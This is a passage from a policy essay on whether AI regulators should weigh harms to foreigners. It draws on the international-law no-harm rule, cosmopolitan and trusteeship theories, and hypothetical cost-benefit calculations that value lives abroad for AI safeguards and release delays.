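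Corfu Channel is therefore the better starting point for AI, and governments have already argued about how it applies to computers. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts by computer. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to the law on cyber operations, treats due diligence as binding online, and several European governments agree. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to establish a general legal duty of due diligence.

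The American position is hard to reconcile with Corfu Channel, but customary law depends on what states do and accept as law, so the objection of the leading AI power carries some weight. The case for a legal duty is strongest when AI physically harms people on a large scale and the government had good reason to expect it, and weakest for fraud and other financial losses. National self-interest also gives a regulator the least reason to prevent those losses.

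### Answering for a private company

A state can be responsible for harm caused by a company it did not direct, because the state breaks the law by failing to regulate the company with due diligence. A government might argue that OpenAI or Google caused the harm and no official was involved, but the International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument about private emitters. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry carefully enough.

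A state also cannot plead that its laws gave officials too little power. During the American Civil War, British shipbuilders supplied the Confederacy with warships, including the *Alabama*, which attacked Union merchant ships. Britain told an arbitration tribunal that it had taken the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. In 1872 the tribunal ruled against Britain and objected that it had overlooked a neutral state's duty to amend inadequate laws.

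If the no-harm rule covers AI, the United States could not excuse itself by saying that SB 53 gives California no power to block a release, or that Congress could not agree on a federal law. The federal government answers to other countries for what California does or fails to do. A voluntary testing scheme might count as proper care if developers cooperated and officials acted on the results. It would be harder to defend if a developer refused to take part and then released a model that officials believed could cause a catastrophe.

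Showing that a state failed in its duty is easier than winning compensation. The court held that a state can break the law before its failure causes any damage. But to get compensation, the injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the failure and its loss. In an AI case, it would have to show that better regulation would have changed the model, that the change would have stopped the attacker, and that the attacker had no good substitute.

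### When no court can compel a state

Canada paid for the damage from the smelter because it had agreed to arbitrate and to carry out the award. The International Court of Justice can also decide a dispute between states only if both have consented, either for that case or in advance. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and China has not given one. Kenya could not bring either country before the court over an AI model unless a particular treaty gave the court jurisdiction. The General Assembly can request an advisory opinion without the consent of the states concerned, but the opinion is not binding. Under the 2001 articles, a party to a dispute can insist on an impartial fact-finding commission, but the articles are not binding either.

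Winning in court doesn't guarantee payment either. In 1949 the court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 for the Corfu Channel losses. Albania refused, and the two countries settled only in the 1990s.

A legal duty can still affect what governments do. A country that has suffered a breach may respond with countermeasures, which are proportionate steps that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation. Countermeasures are more useful to a rich country like Australia than to a poor one like Malawi, which might achieve more with allies. In the climate opinion, the court held that states owe their duties to protect the climate to the whole international community, so even a state that has suffered no harm may demand that a breach stop. This reasoning depends on a shared interest in the atmosphere and the oceans. Similar reasoning might apply to a pandemic that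 threatened every country, but it would not apply to a scam that affected only Kenya.

Small countries can also use the General Assembly. Vanuatu, which has about 300,000 people, led the campaign for the climate opinion, and the Assembly put the questions to the court without a vote in 2023. Other countries could campaign for the Assembly to ask the court what states must do to prevent AI systems on their territory from harming people elsewhere. The answer would give officials in the United States and China a clearer legal standard to cite, if their own statutes let them consider it, but it would not bind either country.

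## The case for counting foreigners as equals

The no-harm rule gives a regulator little reason to prevent small losses abroad, or to consider what foreigners lose when a useful model reaches them late. Cosmopolitans think the rule is too narrow because they consider a death in Nairobi as bad as a death in Ohio, whether a regulator caused it, allowed it or only failed to prevent it.

This view has two versions, and the cosmopolitan one sets a stricter standard for regulators. It holds that nationality is no reason to discount a life. Under the trusteeship version, which the Israeli law professor Eyal Benvenisti developed, governments hold their power partly on behalf of humanity, so they must take foreigners' interests into account but may still put their own citizens first.

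### Singer's pond

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by should wade in, even if it means muddying their clothes. Singer explained this with a general principle, that people who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do it. The principle applies regardless of distance. Singer concluded that people in rich countries should do far more for the refugees from East Bengal who were then dying for lack of food, shelter and medical care.

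Peter Singer argues that a passer-by must save a child drowning in a pond, even though he did not push the child in. An official who accepts this argument can't excuse a death abroad on the grounds that a company created the danger and the government merely failed to stop it. Singer's principle also covers a hospital in Chennai waiting for a diagnostic tool, a case that the duty not to harm mostly leaves out.

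Critics usually object that Singer asks too much, because the strongest form of his principle would require people to give until giving more would hurt them as much as it helped others. This objection matters less for an AI regulator, which only decides how safe certain products must be. A more relevant objection is that Singer's passer-by ruins their own clothes, while a regulator imposes costs on other people. If citizens have appointed the regulator to look after them, a cosmopolitan has to explain why it should look after anyone else.

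### Why citizens come first, when they do

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Robert Goodin (1988) begins by pointing out that governments must treat foreigners better than citizens in some respects. He uses law as a rough guide to people's settled moral views. A government may tax its citizens when they live abroad, conscript them, or let a factory's fumes damage their homes, but it may not do the same to foreigners in their own countries. It may also limit what its citizens can recover after an industrial accident. For example, American law capped the liability of nuclear plant operators, and Goodin gives the figure as $560 million. He argues that if a reactor near Detroit had melted down and contaminated Canada, the cap would not have limited Canadians' claims under international law.

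These examples are hard to reconcile with the view that shared nationality simply strengthens the duties people already have. If it did, poisoning a compatriot's air would be worse than poisoning a foreigner's. Many countries also differ from a club for mutual benefit, whose members accept burdens in return for services. Such a club would admit guest workers who contribute more than they receive, and it would expel people born with disabilities so severe that they can never contribute. Many countries deny these workers the benefits of citizenship, and they keep the disabled citizens, as most people think they should.

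Goodin argues that everyone has the same general duties to everyone else, and that citizenship is a way of dividing up the work of fulfilling them. If hundreds of people on a beach all swam out to rescue one swimmer, they would get in each other's way, and several might drown, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard has a special duty to the swimmer because of the appointment, not because the swimmer matters more than other people. Similarly, a hospital patient does better with one doctor than with a small share of every doctor's time.

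Goodin says that if a clerical error leaves a patient without a doctor, all the hospital's doctors are responsible for that patient. Likewise, when a state cannot or will not protect its people, responsibility for them passes to the other states as a group. He thinks the present division of the world works so badly that putting compatriots first is "often—perhaps ordinarily—wrong".

The hospital analogy fits frontier AI well, because Malawi's government cannot test the most capable models or order a developer to fix them. Goodin admits that a duty shared by all states leaves open which of them must act. Refugees suffer from this, since each country can wait for another to take them in. The problem is smaller for AI, because most frontier developers are in two countries. Goodin also says that when only one person can save a drowning swimmer, that person has the duty to do so without being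 appointed.

Goodin starts by presuming that people have no basic duties to compatriots, then shows that he can explain most of ordinary practice without such duties. That presumption is a weak point, because David Miller, who believes that shared nationality itself creates obligations, can reject it. Goodin replies that institutions should respect national feeling where it exists, but that Miller gives no reason why people ought to have it or why they should not extend it to the whole world.

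The theory also supports equal weight less often than its cosmopolitan starting point suggests. The examples of fumes and reactors involve damage that crosses a border, so they support the no-harm rule at least as strongly as they support equal weight. Goodin would also normally leave a state to protect its own people if it can, so he gives an American regulator only a weak reason to protect Malawians from a scam that Malawi's police could handle.

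### Who should have a say

Giving weight to foreigners' interests is different from letting foreigners take part in the decision, and a regulator can do either without the other. Goodin discusses participation in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A democracy cannot decide by vote who its voters are, because that vote would already need an electorate. Countries usually rely on shared territory or history, which Goodin thinks makes sense mainly because neighbours affect one another's interests. He concludes that who takes part should depend directly on whose interests are affected. By that standard, foreign fishers should have a say in a national fishing quota that binds only domestic boats but changes the catch of foreign ones.

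Giving a say to everyone a decision actually affects is hard, because who they are depends on what the voters decide. If an agency licenses a model and criminals then use it to rob people in Kenya, the victims should have had a say, but nobody could have identified them before the decision. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome would affect. Since voters could in principle put almost anything on the agenda, he accepts that this means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

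He knows this is impossible, and suggests that international law could instead compensate people whose interests a foreign decision damages. Goodin's *Democratically Binding* (2011) adds that even an ideal democracy with no limit on who may vote would need some limits on what people may vote about.

Narrower tests have their own problems. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether every interest counts or only especially important ones, and whether an effect must be actual, probable or merely possible. A test that counted only probable effects would include Kenyans who use mobile money if a model's safeguards were known to fail in Swahili, but would exclude people who face a small chance of dying in an AI-enabled pandemic, even though the possible harm to them is greater.

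Another principle gives a say only to people who are subject to the law in question. An American licensing rule binds developers in America, so on a simple reading this principle would leave out nearly everyone abroad. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties even in its best version, and suggest treating it as one part of the broader principle about affected interests.

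*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* finds Goodin's broad reading the only coherent one, but objects that the principle, read this way, can no longer serve its original purpose of setting boundaries. It also questions whether rights to take part should be equal if they depend on people's interests. Someone in Nairobi who could lose their savings has more at stake than someone in Chicago who would wait a month for a better chatbot, and might deserve more influence over the decision.

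The cosmopolitan case for giving foreigners equal weight does not depend on holding a vote of 8 billion people before each AI release, which no agency could do. Officials can estimate deaths abroad without knowing exactly who should have been in the electorate.

### Governments as trustees of humanity

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2013) looks for duties that existing governments could accept. He compares countries in the past to large estates separated by rivers or deserts. Today, he writes, a country is more like a small apartment in a crowded high-rise with two hundred families and no way to move out. What one family does in its own rooms affects the neighbours, even if it never enters theirs.

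Benvenisti gives three reasons why a government owes something to people outside its borders, which he summarised for an online *AJIL Symposium* on the article. The first is self-determination. Peoples have a right to control their own lives, and they lose some of that control when they have no part in decisions by foreign governments that shape their opportunities. The second is the equal moral worth of all individuals, which obliges a government to justify treating foreigners differently from citizens. The third is that the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it for itself owes the rest of humanity an explanation. The corresponding grounds in his 2011 draft were democratic participation, human rights and the sovereign's power to exclude others.

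The argument from self-determination fits AI best, because decisions in Washington about a handful of companies can change schools, banks and hospitals in countries that have no influence over those decisions. The argument from territory fits less well, because companies make AI models, whereas rivers and oil fields existed before any state claimed them. The argument might still apply to a state's exclusive power to regulate what happens on its land.

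From these grounds Benvenisti derives a short list of minimum duties:

- Governments must take foreigners' interests into account when they make and carry out policy.
- They must give a voice to the people whom their policies affect.
- They must accommodate foreign interests when this costs their own country nothing, and in a catastrophe they may have to accept some cost.

The duties apply to legislatures, executives and courts, and they do not depend on a treaty. They also hold when other governments fail to meet them, although a government may consider that failure in its decisions.

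Benvenisti does not require a government to give foreigners equal weight, let them vote or share its wealth with them. He kept his list of duties short because states do not yet have a system for sharing the burden fairly, and because he wanted to leave governments room to favour their own citizens. He thinks international law already contains some of these duties, for example in the rule against abusing a legal right and in rights of passage through straits. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of his research project also says that the law already imposes duties towards outsiders.

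Even these modest duties would have made a difference after the Medicare breach. If an American regulator had known about it, telling Australia would have cost the United States almost nothing. The duties less clearly require testing a model's safeguards in Swahili, because that costs the developer a little. A government that read "costless" strictly could decline to require the tests, however many Kenyans they would protect.

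### The International Court of Justice and the 2026 essay

In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice used Benvenisti's phrase "trustees of humanity", though not quite in his sense. The opinion applies it to "present generations", whose task is to preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on. The trustees are therefore the people alive today rather than states, and the beneficiaries are future people rather than foreigners. The court added that fairness between generations guides the interpretation of other rules but cannot override them.

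In *Trustees of Humanity*, an essay he posted in May, Benvenisti (2026) argues that the opinion supports his theory of trusteeship. He reads the opinion as rejecting the idea that a sovereign is responsible only to its own people, placing sovereignty within a wider order, and requiring states to act with others in mind. He also thinks that the judges developed trusteeship in ways he had not foreseen, and that it can settle when states' duties over greenhouse gas emissions began, a question the judges left open.

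The phrase alone is weak support, since the court used it once, to explain a principle of interpretation. Benvenisti's broader reading is better supported, because the court did hold that states owe each other duties of care over the climate. But those duties come from the no-harm rule and treaties, so a lawyer could accept them and still reject trusteeship altogether.

### Whether the theory is needed

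In *AJIL Symposium*, Christopher McCrudden tested Benvenisti's theory on a British dispute. Some politicians wanted the United Kingdom to leave the European Convention on Human Rights, and Parliament was resisting the European court's ruling on prisoners' right to vote. Governments with worse human rights records might treat this as permission to defy the court. McCrudden agreed that Britain might have a duty to consider that effect, but he thought simpler reasons would explain it. Britain benefits from stable democracies nearby, it promised to follow the court's judgments when it joined the Convention, and it belongs to a community of European states.

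Those simpler reasons are much weaker for AI. The United States has little self-interest in preventing thefts from Kenyan mobile money accounts, and it has made no binding promise to Kenya about AI models. The two countries could belong to the same community only if that community included everyone, which brings the argument close to Benvenisti's. McCrudden finds shared membership an attractive basis for such duties and complains that Benvenisti rejects it without really arguing for his scepticism about an "international community".

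McCrudden's other objections are harder to answer. He complains that Benvenisti never explains why people have equal moral worth, although the reason affects what they owe each other. If the reason is human dignity, for example, states might only have to avoid violating foreigners' basic rights, which is a much narrower duty than considering them in every policy. He also finds no evidence that humanity ever granted states their territory. Benvenisti's *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015) traces the underlying idea back to Cicero, who compared states to theatregoers with a right to their seats for the length of the show. That shows the idea is old, but not that any grant took place. Kant's version of the argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a historical event. It says that nobody originally had more right than anyone else to a particular place.

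Equal duties for all states also mean that Haiti would owe the United States the same consideration that the United States owes Haiti. McCrudden worries about how this would affect weak countries. In practice, a duty to consider effects on foreigners would require the most work from countries whose decisions have large effects abroad. Haiti has no frontier developers, so its officials would have little to consider about AI. They might have more work in other fields and few staff to do it.

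### Whether Washington already listens

Peter Spiro raised nearly the opposite objection in *Eyal Benvenisti’s World Is Already Here (Even in the United States)*. He thought the United States was unlikely to adopt formal reforms, such as a statement of each major policy's effects abroad, but argued that foreigners already get a hearing there. Foreign companies hire lobbyists, foreign governments try to influence officials at every level, and campaign groups take up causes that nobody else represents. Spiro considered Benvenisti's proposal conservative because it would mostly organize existing practice.

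These channels favour foreigners who are rich, organised or already well informed. A European bank that wants early access to an American model can pay a lobbyist, but a market trader in Kisumu who might lose her savings to a scam cannot. Spiro concedes that campaign groups prefer issues they have some chance of winning. Nobody can lobby about a danger they haven't heard of, and even Australia, a rich and close ally, did not know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI reported it. An official who hears from a lobbyist can also ignore the foreign interest completely, which Benvenisti would not allow.

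### The history of empire

Conquerors have often claimed to act for humanity. In *Sovereign Trusteeship and Empire*, Fitzmaurice (2015) shows how they used ideas very close to Benvenisti's. In the 1530s the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued that all people belong to one community and therefore have a right to travel and communicate. English colonists later used this argument to justify war. By 1609 the Virginia Company expected its growing fleet to provoke the Powhatan people, and planned to treat their resistance as a breach of human fellowship and therefore as grounds for conquest.

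At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers declared that they wanted to improve the "moral and material well-being" of Africans. One result was the Congo Free State of King Leopold II of Belgium, under which several million people died. The editors' *Introduction* to the 2015 journal issue containing Fitzmaurice's article says this history led most scholars to abandon the idea of trusteeship for decades.

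Benvenisti answers that he uses the idea to limit powerful states. His theory requires a government to let foreigners be heard in its own decisions, because he assumes they have good reason to distrust it. The theory gives no country a right to intervene in another. He prefers "trustee" to gentler words such as "steward" because its history reminds people how easily rulers abuse such a role. Fitzmaurice is less reassured, but he doesn't think the past makes the idea unusable. He compares political concepts to tools, and says one must look at what a government is doing when it appeals to them.

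An agency that counts Kenyan deaths when it regulates a company in California takes no power over Kenya, so the comparison with empire is weak. It becomes stronger if the agency keeps a model from Kenyans for their own good without asking them, or if a government presents a restriction that helps its own industry as concern for foreigners. In both cases, Benvenisti's duty to give foreigners a voice offers some protection, because Kenyans could say they want the model.

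### Self-government

About 96% of people live outside the United States. If American officials gave everyone's interests equal weight in every decision, the interests of Americans would often lose, and elections would matter much less. Citizens would still choose their government, but it would work mainly for people who had not chosen it. This is a serious objection to the cosmopolitan version if that version applies to all policy. It has little force against Benvenisti, who thinks governments may put citizens first.

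In *Sovereignty and the Right to Be Left Alone* (2016), the law professor Mattias Kumm tries to separate the decisions that belong to a country from those that don't. He accepts that citizens govern themselves through states, and that decisions should normally be made at the more local level. But he thinks a country loses this authority when its policy may impose an unjust burden on outsiders. One of his examples is a country that builds nuclear power stations near its border, with safety standards that its neighbours consider dangerously low. The country's citizens are entitled to accept that risk for themselves but not to impose it on their neighbours.

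Kumm goes further than Benvenisti. He argues that even a democratic government that honestly considers its neighbours has no authority to settle a reasonable disagreement with them alone, and that it must help build international law that can. Very little of that law exists for AI, so his theory offers limited help to a regulator who must decide next month. It also lets a government decide alone only where outsiders have no claim of justice, and few decisions about a widely used model may meet that condition.

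A cosmopolitan can avoid most of the problem by limiting the demand to AI licensing. A legislature could still favor its own citizens on schools, pensions and taxes, but tell one agency to count deaths abroad the same as deaths at home when it licenses AI models. Voters would have made that choice through their representatives and could reverse it.

### One licensing decision

Suppose an American agency licenses frontier models. A developer wants to release a model now, but tests show that its safeguards are weak in several African and Asian languages. The agency could delay the release by three months so that the developer can fix them. The agency's economists value each prevented death at $10 million, regardless of country, and expect the following effects.

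The delay would prevent 10 deaths in the United States and 90 abroad. It would also cause 20 deaths abroad, because clinics would have to wait for a medical tool based on the model. Apart from these deaths, it would cost Americans $300 million in lost benefits and people abroad another $300 million. The result depends on how much weight the agency gives to gains and losses abroad.

| Weight on effects abroad | Gains from delay | Losses from delay | Decision |
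|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $300 million | License now |
| One quarter | $325 million | $425 million | License now |
| Equal | $1 billion | $800 million | Delay |

The delay passes only if effects abroad count for more than half as much as effects at home. A cosmopolitan, who counts them equally, would therefore delay the model. Benvenisti's minimum duties would forbid the agency to give foreigners no weight, but would allow it to give them a quarter of the weight it gives Americans. The agency would have to estimate the effects abroad, hear from the people concerned and have a good reason for favouring Americans. If it did all this, it could license the model and still meet its duty to consider foreigners.

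The duty to accommodate foreigners when doing so leaves citizens no worse off could still change the terms of the licence. The developer might, for example, switch off the most dangerous functions in languages with weaker safeguards until it had repaired those safeguards. If this left Americans no worse off, and speakers of those languages preferred it to an immediate full release, the agency should require it. The exception for catastrophes might also apply if the expected harm were far larger, as with an attack that could shut down hospitals across East Africa. Benvenisti doesn't specify in his summary how many deaths make a catastrophe or how much a government must then spend.

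Equal weight can also favour an earlier release. Suppose delaying a different model would prevent 40 deaths in the United States, but 100 patients abroad would die waiting for it. A cosmopolitan would license the model at once. An agency that followed Benvenisti could still protect the 40 Americans, but it would have to look for a way to help the patients without any loss to its own country, perhaps by letting foreign clinics use the model under supervision before its general release.

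## Whether counting foreigners would change decisions

In the licensing example, delaying the model was worthwhile only if effects abroad counted for more than half as much as effects at home. A simple formula finds the turning point in other decisions too. A precaution passes if

*domestic benefit + w × foreign benefit > domestic cost + w × foreign cost*

where *w* is the weight on foreigners. It runs from 0, when they don't count at all, to 1, when they count as much as residents, and it applies to costs as well as benefits.

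Changing *w* can change the answer only if the precaution leaves one group better off and the other worse off. If residents lose and foreigners gain, the precaution passes once *w* exceeds the residents' net loss divided by the foreigners' net gain. For the hypothetical rule discussed earlier, that threshold is one sixth. If residents gain and foreigners lose, the precaution passes only if *w* is below the residents' net gain divided by the foreigners' net loss.

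The three decisions below are hypothetical. The calculations use populations of 340 million for the United States and 8.2 billion for the world. A prevented death at home is worth $14.2 million, the 2025 value in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). A prevented death abroad is worth either the same or about $2.5 million. The lower figure is the $2.7 million world average from the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, adjusted to exclude Americans.

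A lower value for foreign lives is a separate discount from *w*, and the two multiply. An agency that valued a foreign life at $2.5 million and set *w* at one half would count a death abroad as less than a tenth of a death at home.

### A safeguard against extinction

Suppose Americans would pay the whole cost of a safeguard that lowers the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the cut in catastrophic risk that Shulman and Thornley assumed for their package. The safeguard would prevent 3,400 expected deaths in the United States and 78,600 abroad. The benefit would be about $48 billion if regulators count only residents, $245 billion if they count foreigners at the lower value, and $1.16 trillion if they give every life the American value.

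The weight given to foreigners changes the decision only if the safeguard costs between $48 billion and $1.16 trillion. A cheaper safeguard passes and a more expensive one fails, however the agency counts foreigners. Most safeguards would probably cost much less than $48 billion, since Shulman and Thornley allowed only $10 billion for a decade of AI safety and governance. The cost of a long halt to frontier development could easily fall within the range.

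If the safeguard cost $100 billion, a regulator that counted only domestic welfare would reject it. One that followed national self-interest would probably do the same, unless other countries shared the cost or it counted Americans' concern for foreigners. In *Valuing Foreign Lives*, Rowell and Wexler (2014) recommend that, by default, the government spend on protecting foreigners what its own residents would be willing to pay. If every life is assigned the American value, giving foreigners a weight of about one twentieth is enough to justify the safeguard. Dana's estimate of one eighth, inferred from foreign aid, would justify it, but his crude survey-based estimate of one fiftieth would not.

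The no-harm view doesn't give a specific weight for risks to foreigners. It probably favours the safeguard, because even a small chance of disastrous harm calls for proper care, and the United States can afford a lot of it. But a government could still question whether proper care requires accepting a cost of $100 billion.

### A danger that stays abroad

Now suppose an AI agent might shut down a power grid in South Asia during a heat wave and kill 50,000 people, none of them American. A safeguard that costs an American developer $200 million would lower the chance of this by 1 in 1,000, preventing 50 expected deaths. That benefit is worth nothing if only residents count, $125 million at the lower foreign value, and $710 million at the American value.

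The safeguard would fail a purely domestic analysis however little it cost. On the self-interest view, each death would have to cost the United States $4 million, through lost trade or otherwise, before prevention paid for itself. If foreign deaths are assigned the American value, a cosmopolitan would approve the safeguard, and so would anyone who gave foreigners a weight of more than about 0.28. If they are assigned the lower value, the safeguard fails even when foreigners get full weight.

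The no-harm view supports this safeguard more clearly than the domestic figures do. The deaths would be physical harm on a disastrous scale, and the danger would come from a company under American control. If officials could foresee the danger, they would have trouble explaining why they had not required a $200 million fix.

### A delay that costs foreigners more than it saves them

In the last illustration, a regulator can delay a model. The delay would bring safety benefits worth $5 billion at home and $4 billion abroad. It would cost $3 billion at home and $10 billion abroad, where people would wait longer for better medicine and other benefits.

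Delaying the model gains residents $2 billion on balance and loses foreigners $6 billion, so the delay is justified only if a foreigner's dollar counts for less than one third of a resident's. A regulator that counted only residents would delay the model. One that counted everyone equally would compare $9 billion of benefits with $13 billion of costs and allow the release.

The no-harm view leads to the opposite conclusion from cosmopolitanism here, because it usually treats lost benefits as a failure to help rather than as harm. An agency that counted the danger to foreigners but not what they would lose by waiting would find that delay brings $9 billion in benefits and only $3 billion in costs. It would confidently delay the model, leaving foreigners worse off.

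| View | $100 billion extinction safeguard | $200 million grid safeguard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic welfare | No | No | Yes |
| Self-interest | Only if others share the cost or citizens' concern counts | Only if each death costs the country over $4 million | Yes |
| No-harm | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Cosmopolitan, same value for every life | Yes | Yes | No |

### Why countries spend too little on shared risks

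Suppose ten identical countries face the same danger. A safeguard costs $30 billion and is worth $10 billion to each of them. No country will buy it alone, although it would be worth $100 billion to the ten together.

The same thing happens with smaller steps. A country that counts only its own losses will keep adding precautions until the last dollar brings its people a dollar of benefit. Reducing an extinction risk protects everyone, and Americans are only about 4% of the world's people. If every life has the same value, the last dollar the United States spends brings the world about $24 of benefit, and the next dollar, which it doesn't spend, would bring nearly as much. New Zealand would stop much sooner, because it has only about one in 1,600 of the world's people. Each country also has a reason to cut back when another spends more, since the other's spending protects it too.

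For AI, an agreement between two countries would close much of the gap. The United States and China host most frontier developers and have about 21% of the world's people. If they agreed to count losses in both countries but nowhere else, the last dollar spent would produce about $5 of benefit worldwide instead of $24.

Countries that care only about themselves can still want a common rule. Kotchen (2016), in *Which Social Cost of Carbon*, finds that every country would want all countries to adopt a value for carbon damage above its own domestic figure. In the ten-country example, if a rule made each country pay $30 billion for a safeguard, and the benefits added up, each would receive $100 billion of protection.

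Countries might still disagree about how strict the rule should be. In Kotchen's model, a country's preferred value can be higher or lower than the true global damage. A country with no AI developers might want very strict safety rules because companies elsewhere would bear most of the cost, unless its people expected to lose a lot from slower releases.

### Whether local income should set the value of a life

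Whether the grid safeguard passes depends on whether a South Asian life is valued at $14.2 million or $2.5 million. Governments have disputed this choice before. In 1995, a draft chapter for the UN's climate panel valued deaths in rich countries at ten times those in poor ones. India's environment minister called this "absurd and discriminatory", and the summary that governments negotiated implicitly rejected it, according to *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change* (Bressler and Heal, 2022). The EPA nevertheless used income-based values for deaths abroad in its 2023 estimate of carbon damage. It gives every life within the United States the same value regardless of income (Michigan Public, 2023).

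Analysts rarely have good local figures, so they usually adjust one from a richer country. Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, give the standard formula:

*value abroad = value at home × (income abroad ÷ income at home)^elasticity*

The elasticity measures how fast the value changes with income. A country with a tenth of the income gets a tenth of the value if the elasticity is 1, and about one thirtieth if it is 1.5. For Tanzania, the OECD calculates about $240,000 with an elasticity of 1 and $127,000 with 1.5.

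The evidence behind such numbers is thin. Robinson and colleagues looked for studies from 172 countries that had been low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years. They found 26 that met their criteria, from 15 countries, none of which was still classed as low-income. Even the income figure is open to dispute, because Malawi's income per person in 2015 was $1,120 after adjustment for local prices but $340 at exchange rates.

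The $2.5 million figure is no more certain. The OECD values an American life at $8.5 million, so by its estimates the average foreign life is worth about 29% as much as an American one. Applying that ratio to the Transportation Department's much higher figure of $14.2 million gives $4.1 million per foreign life. The grid safeguard would then be worth $205 million and would barely pass.

The main defence of local values is that they reflect what people would give up for their own safety. Viscusi and Schoonover, in *Equitable Assignment of Standing for Intergenerational and International Environmental Policies*, argue that people in a poor country would make that choice with their own resources, not those of Americans. The average American will pay nearly $1,000 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and in some countries that is most of a year's income. If Malawi's government spent at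 that rate, it would have to take the money from food or schools.

But local values give the poor very little protection. Viscusi and Schoonover considered a climate policy that lowered death rates equally everywhere. Replacing the American value with values proportional to income cut the total benefit by 81% and the benefit to the poorest quarter of countries by 98%.

Bressler and Heal see good reasons for income-based values of life when the people who benefit from a precaution also pay for it, or when someone compensates those who lose. Neither condition holds when Americans burn fuel and people in Niger die from the heat. Some economists reply that a policy is worthwhile if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. But American and British agencies don't apply that principle at home, where they value every life equally, and Bressler and Heal think climate change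 is a poor place to start applying it.

Their argument applies directly to the grid safeguard. An American developer would pay for it, so no family in South Asia would have to choose between the safeguard and food. The amount such a family could afford is therefore a poor reason to leave them in danger.

The argument is less clear for the delay, because foreigners both gain and lose from it. They lose more than they gain whatever value the agency puts on their lives, but a low value makes both amounts small beside the effects on Americans. If all the effects abroad are deaths, valuing each at $2.5 million cuts the foreign benefit from $4 billion to about $0.7 billion and the foreign cost from $10 billion to about $1.8 billion. The delay then passes even when foreign effects get full weight, although it would cause about 420 more deaths abroad than it prevented there. An agency that uses low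 values can therefore deny foreigners access to a useful model as well as protection from a dangerous one.

An agency could also treat everyone equally by using the world average for every life instead of the American figure, but Americans would then get less protection than they are willing to pay for, and the grid safeguard would still fail, at $135 million. Bressler and Heal prefer to weight all the money in the analysis by how much it matters to the people who gain or lose it. If a dollar matters 40 times as much to someone with a fortieth of the income, lives are again valued equally, and a cost to a poor farmer counts for more than the same cost to a rich shareholder. White House guidance approved income weights of this kind in 2023, but President Trump has since rescinded it (Viscusi 2025).

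How an analysis weighs harm to people in different countries can affect its result more than almost anything else. In *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, Bressler (2025) calculated the damage from one tonne of carbon dioxide in four ways, using the same model and the same projected deaths. The damage was $237 when lives were valued by local income and $380 when every life was valued at the world average. Income weights raised it to $3,567, and an approach that also gives priority to the worst off raised it to $11,839. Switching between the discount rates in a famous dispute over how much to discount the future changed the result only fourfold.

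An AI regulator would find few precedents outside climate policy. Bressler and Heal knew of no American regulatory analysis that had explicitly projected deaths abroad and put a price on them. A 1996 NASA study of the space station considered deaths from falling debris in other countries but did not give them a money value. Bressler and Heal think the method governments choose for carbon may set a precedent for other global risks, such as a leak from a high-security laboratory that starts a pandemic. They also want agencies to publish the expected number of deaths before converting it into money, which would let readers apply a different value.

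### When nobody knows the probability

The illustrations' figures for how much each safeguard would lower the risk are assumptions. A real regulator would have to estimate them, and no AI catastrophe has happened often enough to calculate a rate. Risks are hard to estimate even for better-studied dangers. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, looked for estimates of seven possible disasters, including nuclear terrorism and a very deadly virus, and found the literature "very limited".

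For a shared catastrophe, this uncertainty can matter more than the weight on foreigners. Counting everyone equally makes the extinction safeguard 24 times as valuable as counting only Americans. But its value to Americans alone varies a hundredfold, from $4.8 billion to $483 billion, if it might lower the risk by anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Two officials who give foreigners the same weight may therefore disagree about whether to require a safeguard that costs $100 billion, because they estimate the risk reduction differently.

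Better estimates would not settle the grid case, because a purely domestic analysis gives no value to preventing the 50,000 deaths even if they are certain. The weight given to foreigners therefore matters most for exported harm. The decision about the delay is closer, since a cosmopolitan would reach the opposite conclusion if the safety benefits were 45% larger than the agency thought.

Instead of choosing a probability of disaster, an agency can calculate how much a precaution would have to reduce that probability to justify its cost. To justify $100 billion, the extinction safeguard must lower the risk by about 1 in 48,000 if only Americans count, or 1 in 1.2 million if everyone counts equally. At the American value, the grid safeguard must lower the chance of disaster by about 1 in 3,550. Tests of how often an agent attacks a simulated grid might help officials judge the figure for the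 grid safeguard, but not those for the extinction safeguard.

Adding up benefits also becomes unreliable when the stakes are very large. If every life is given the American value, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000 would be worth $116 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. Martin and Pindyck show that benefits this large cannot simply be added together. In one of their examples, each of two disasters would halve future consumption. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent one, but only 60% to prevent both, because each sacrifice makes the next more painful. If preventing each disaster costs 35%, both projects pass separate cost-benefit tests, yet society does best by preventing only one. A regulator that counts the whole world will face this problem sooner, because each danger will seem to justify more spending.

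## Whether other countries reciprocate: the record of carbon accounting

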